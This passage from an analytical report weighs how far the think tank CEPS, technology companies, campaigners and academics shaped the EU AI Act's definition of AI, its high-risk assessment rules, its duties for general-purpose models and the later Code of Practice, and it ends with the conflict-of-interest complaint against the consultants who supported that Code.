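A member of Parliament who supported the bill could use that sentence to answer an opponent, but it would not help the member decide how to amend the bill. This is the substantiating use of research that Boswell describes. Madiega drew mainly on academics for the definition of AI, the risk classes and enforcement, especially two teams of legal scholars led by Nathalie Smuha, the expert group's former coordinator, and Martin Ebers. The briefing uses CEPS only as a source on costs, though one briefing cannot represent everything that Parliament's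 committees and the Commission wrote over three years.

### What each side asked for

Renda wrote two papers on the bill with Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022) examines how companies build AI systems out of one another's products. *What's in a name?* (Renda and Engler, 2023) discusses the definition of AI.

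CEPS's website lists 6,422 downloads of the paper by Engler and Renda and 3,786 of the one by Renda and Engler. Open Future (2022) also passed on the earlier paper's recommendations to its readers in *CEPS paper on reconciling the AI value chain with the AI Act*.

The table compares these two papers with some of the demands that Madiega collected from other groups.

| Provision | CEPS authors | Business groups | Campaigners and academics | Final Act |
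|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Broad, possibly the OECD's, with an AI Office specifying what is high-risk in each sector | Narrower, leaving out ordinary software | Smuha's team: cover all software used in high-risk areas | Aligned with the OECD's revised definition; not meant to cover simple traditional software |
| Who assesses high-risk systems | No recommendation to change self-assessment | European Digital SME Alliance: no overly strict requirements | Smuha's team: consider independent checks for some systems | Self-assessment for many systems, an outside body for some |
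| General-purpose AI models | Voluntary code, help for firms that build on the models, exemption for open source | European Enterprises Alliance: clearer division of roles | Consumer group BEUC: basic duties for all AI systems | Binding duties, stricter for the most powerful models; partial exemption for open source |

### The definition of AI

The Commission had proposed to define AI by a list of techniques that it could update later. The Council narrowed this to systems that "infer" how to complete a task and have some autonomy. Renda and Engler objected that the Council's wording might leave out software that follows rules written by people and cover little beyond machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data.

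They argued that rule-based software can also discriminate, and that a person it turns down may know as little about the reasons as someone turned down by a neural network. They also thought a narrow definition would let companies evade the law by training a model and then translating it into step-by-step code. In reply to the complaint that a broad definition would over-regulate, they said the law would impose no duties on most systems that count as AI, since most are not high-risk.

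Parliament and the Council eventually aligned the definition of AI with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. This may not have been due to Renda and Engler, who had suggested a broad definition "possibly in line with" the OECD's. Parliament's industry committee had recommended the OECD definition before their paper came out, and the OECD revised its own wording afterwards.

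The final definition of AI is narrower than CEPS's authors wanted. It still uses the verb "infers", and lawmakers did not intend it to cover simpler traditional software. The Big Data Value Association, an industry group, had complained that the Commission's version would cover even the simplest search and sorting algorithms, so the final text suits industry at least as well as it suits CEPS's authors.

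Renda and Engler's most distinctive idea was that an AI Office should work with regulators in each sector to decide which techniques and applications are high-risk. The Commission had originally proposed only a board of national and Commission representatives, but the EU did set up an AI Office. The idea of an AI Office probably did not come from Renda and Engler, who wrote about "the future AI Office" as something already under discussion. The office also differs from the one they had in mind, because it deals mainly with general-purpose models, while the Act itself lists the high-risk uses in an annex.

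### Who assesses high-risk systems

Neither paper by Renda and Engler recommended changing the Commission's plan for self-assessment. This is consistent with the support study's warning about a shortage of outside assessors. Engler and Renda came closest to doing so when they imagined outside audits of large open-source systems, which smaller firms could then rely on.

Academics criticised self-assessment more directly. According to Madiega, the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that most providers could simply declare that their systems followed the rules. Smuha's team wanted lawmakers to consider independent checks before some systems went into use.

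Lawmakers kept the basic arrangement, in which providers can assess many high-risk systems themselves and an outside body takes part for some, such as certain biometric systems. It is hard to credit anyone with keeping it, because companies may have defended self-assessment successfully, or lawmakers may never have come close to dropping it.

At Parliament's request, lawmakers exempted systems on the high-risk list from the requirements if they pose no significant risk of harm, unless they profile people. The European Enterprises Alliance, a business group, had asked for a definition of high risk based on measurable harm. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had asked for rules that depend on a system's impact, with a case-by-case assessment by every operator. Both could claim that the exemption partly met their requests, although AlgorithmWatch wanted more scrutiny and the business group wanted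 less.

The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, has a stronger case for having influenced a related provision. The Commission had proposed making regulatory sandboxes optional for member states. The alliance asked for mandatory sandboxes in every member state, and the final Act requires national authorities to set up at least one. This match is as close as any in the two CEPS papers, but it does not prove influence, because others may have asked for the same thing.

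### Duties for general-purpose AI models

The Commission did not mention general-purpose models in its proposal. Engler and Renda explained why the developers of these models would therefore almost always escape the Act. A system's intended purpose determined whether it was high-risk, and a model made for many tasks has no single intended purpose.

Suppose a small firm builds recruitment software on a large company's model. Under the proposal, the small firm would have to meet all the high-risk requirements, including showing that the finished product was accurate and robust. But it might have access to the model only through an application programming interface (API), which would let it send in text and receive answers without seeing how the model works. It could not then examine the model properly.

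In May 2022 France, which then held the Council presidency, proposed applying many of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose models. Engler and Renda doubted that this would work, because no developer can foresee, document and monitor every use of its model. They wanted developers to say which uses they had planned for, to work with the firms that build on their models, and to be able to sign a voluntary code of conduct. They called these "soft commitments", although they also suggested that the law could require some of the cooperation. They proposed that anyone could publish free and open-source AI without duties under the Act, which would apply only when someone put it to a regulated use.

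The final Act is stricter. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also write technical documentation and give information to firms that build on the model, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations pose systemic risks. Their providers must assess and reduce those risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents.

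The law matches two of Engler and Renda's suggestions. It gives model developers duties of their own and requires them to share information with the firms that use their models. But Engler and Renda themselves say that members of Parliament and national governments had repeatedly called for a fairer division of responsibility between large developers and smaller firms, so the idea was already circulating before CEPS published the paper.

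The authors proposed a code in place of stricter obligations, but the law imposed binding obligations, and companies use the Code of Practice to show that they meet them. Lawmakers also exempted open-source models from only some duties. Parliament's legal affairs committee had proposed a partial exemption before the paper appeared, and Engler had criticised the regulation of open-source AI in a Brookings article a month earlier, so Brookings has as strong a claim to have influenced the exemption as CEPS does.

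The release of ChatGPT is also a more likely reason for the stricter rules than the CEPS paper, which recommended softer ones. CEPS published the paper in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, wrote in its investigation *Coded for Privileged Access* that the release put general-purpose AI squarely on the political agenda.

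Some of the ideas that CEPS's researchers supported came from Parliament. Engler and Renda endorsed a proposal in Parliament's draft report that organisations using high-risk AI should inform the people affected. The final Act contains duties of this kind, including one for employers to tell workers about AI in the workplace. The paper and the Act therefore match on this point, but Parliament proposed it first.

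The paper's call for cooperation came up again when Parliament discussed amending the Act. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reports that parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. This was only Parliament's negotiating position. Lawmakers never adopted the paper's division of the market into seven kinds of value chain, and Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes a different classification for the final law.

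The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, helped to fund the paper by Engler and Renda. The paper had authors from two think tanks and a funder that was itself active in the debate, so any influence it had would be hard to credit to CEPS alone.

### Did technology companies have more influence?

Corporate Europe Observatory thinks that technology companies' lobbying changed the law. Its report *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) used internal documents to argue that American technology companies had reduced safety obligations and won exceptions for some of their main products. The group's *Byte by byte* (2023) reported that technology companies had enjoyed disproportionate access to policymakers that year, often at the highest level, and concluded that they had largely prevented requirements for foundation models (roughly, general-purpose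 models).

Access to officials does not prove that Google influenced the law, just as a seat on the expert group does not prove that Renda did. A company may hold many meetings because officials are listening to it, or because it is losing the argument. The conclusion about foundation models also came too early. It was published in November 2023, and in December the negotiators agreed on binding duties for these models.

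Corporate Europe Observatory later wrote that the December deal had severely watered down most of the binding obligations. The duties may be weaker than those in earlier drafts, but the Commission had proposed none in 2021, so whether the companies won depends on which text the deal is compared with.

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith's study of the 2020 consultation only partly supports the campaigners. It found that businesses wanted laxer rules than other groups but did not oppose regulation altogether. The evidence is also limited because the study measured what organisations wanted two years before ChatGPT, not which of them got it.

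### The Code of Practice

CEPS gained another official role in 2024, when the Commission began work on the Code of Practice and its AI Office hired CEPS, Wavestone and Intellera to support the process. Wavestone had also worked with CEPS on the cost study. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission drafted the Code, and Euronews (2025) reports that about 1,000 participants could comment on it.

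Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors managed relations with participants, handled external communications and collected questions for meetings. They also reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting. Summarising comments gave the contractors the same kind of power that CEPS had in the White Paper consultation. But the insiders described the three contractors as a group, so it is unclear how much of this work CEPS did. The investigation also contains no example of a slanted summary. The Commission holds progress reports and a final report on the work, which might show what each contractor did.

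The same investigation has better evidence of influence by Google and Microsoft. In confidential papers, both companies asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the mandatory risks to the optional ones. The third draft included this change. The request was specific and came before the change, so the evidence is stronger than anything in the record of CEPS's papers.

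The evidence is still not conclusive, because the political climate had also changed. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes that the Commission was now trying to cut red tape and make Europe a leader in AI. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (Chatham House, 2025) reports that some campaigners accused the drafters and the AI Office of favouring American companies, while others praised the drafting process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical.

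Companies that develop general-purpose models had dedicated workshops with the people leading the drafting. American firms made up nearly half of those reportedly invited, 15 in all. Other participants had to submit questions in advance through an online platform and could not unmute themselves in meetings. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, another think tank that followed the process, called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. The Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others, according to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

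### Corporate members and conflicts of interest

CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all of which were invited to the workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory puts the membership fee at €15,000 to €30,000 a year before tax. At those rates, the five companies would together pay €75,000 to €150,000 a year. In return, members get access to task forces and "input on CEPS research priorities".

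The campaigners argued that contractors with such ties were unlikely to give advice that hurt their own clients. EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its ability to work impartially. The Commission had also asked bidders for this contract to declare any conflict of interest.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament, was more cautious. He told the campaigners that ties to companies are not automatically a conflict of interest, and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants. But he thought the arrangement could still be a political and democratic problem, and that much depended on whether the contractors had declared their ties and the Commission had checked them.

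Neither question has a public answer. CEPS and Intellera did not respond to the campaigners, and Wavestone cited customer privacy. The Commission had not replied to follow-up questions by June 2025, according to the complainants' account in Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

That month Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. After an earlier inquiry into a contract with an investment company, the EU had already changed its procurement rules to exclude bidders with professional conflicts of interest, according to the Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration*.

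According to Kroet, the complaint was about Wavestone and Intellera. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award, while Intellera belongs to the Accenture group, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. Kroet named CEPS only as the third contractor. The two consultancies have a more direct commercial interest in AI than CEPS, which takes membership fees from AI companies, and this may be why the campaigners concentrated on them.

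The complaint was not among the three ongoing inquiries on AI that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, described in spring 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. She may have closed the case by then, or may never have opened an inquiry. One of the three inquiries concerned the bodies that write technical standards for AI, and it led her to ask the Commission for more transparency in November 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). That request did not concern CEPS or the other contractors.
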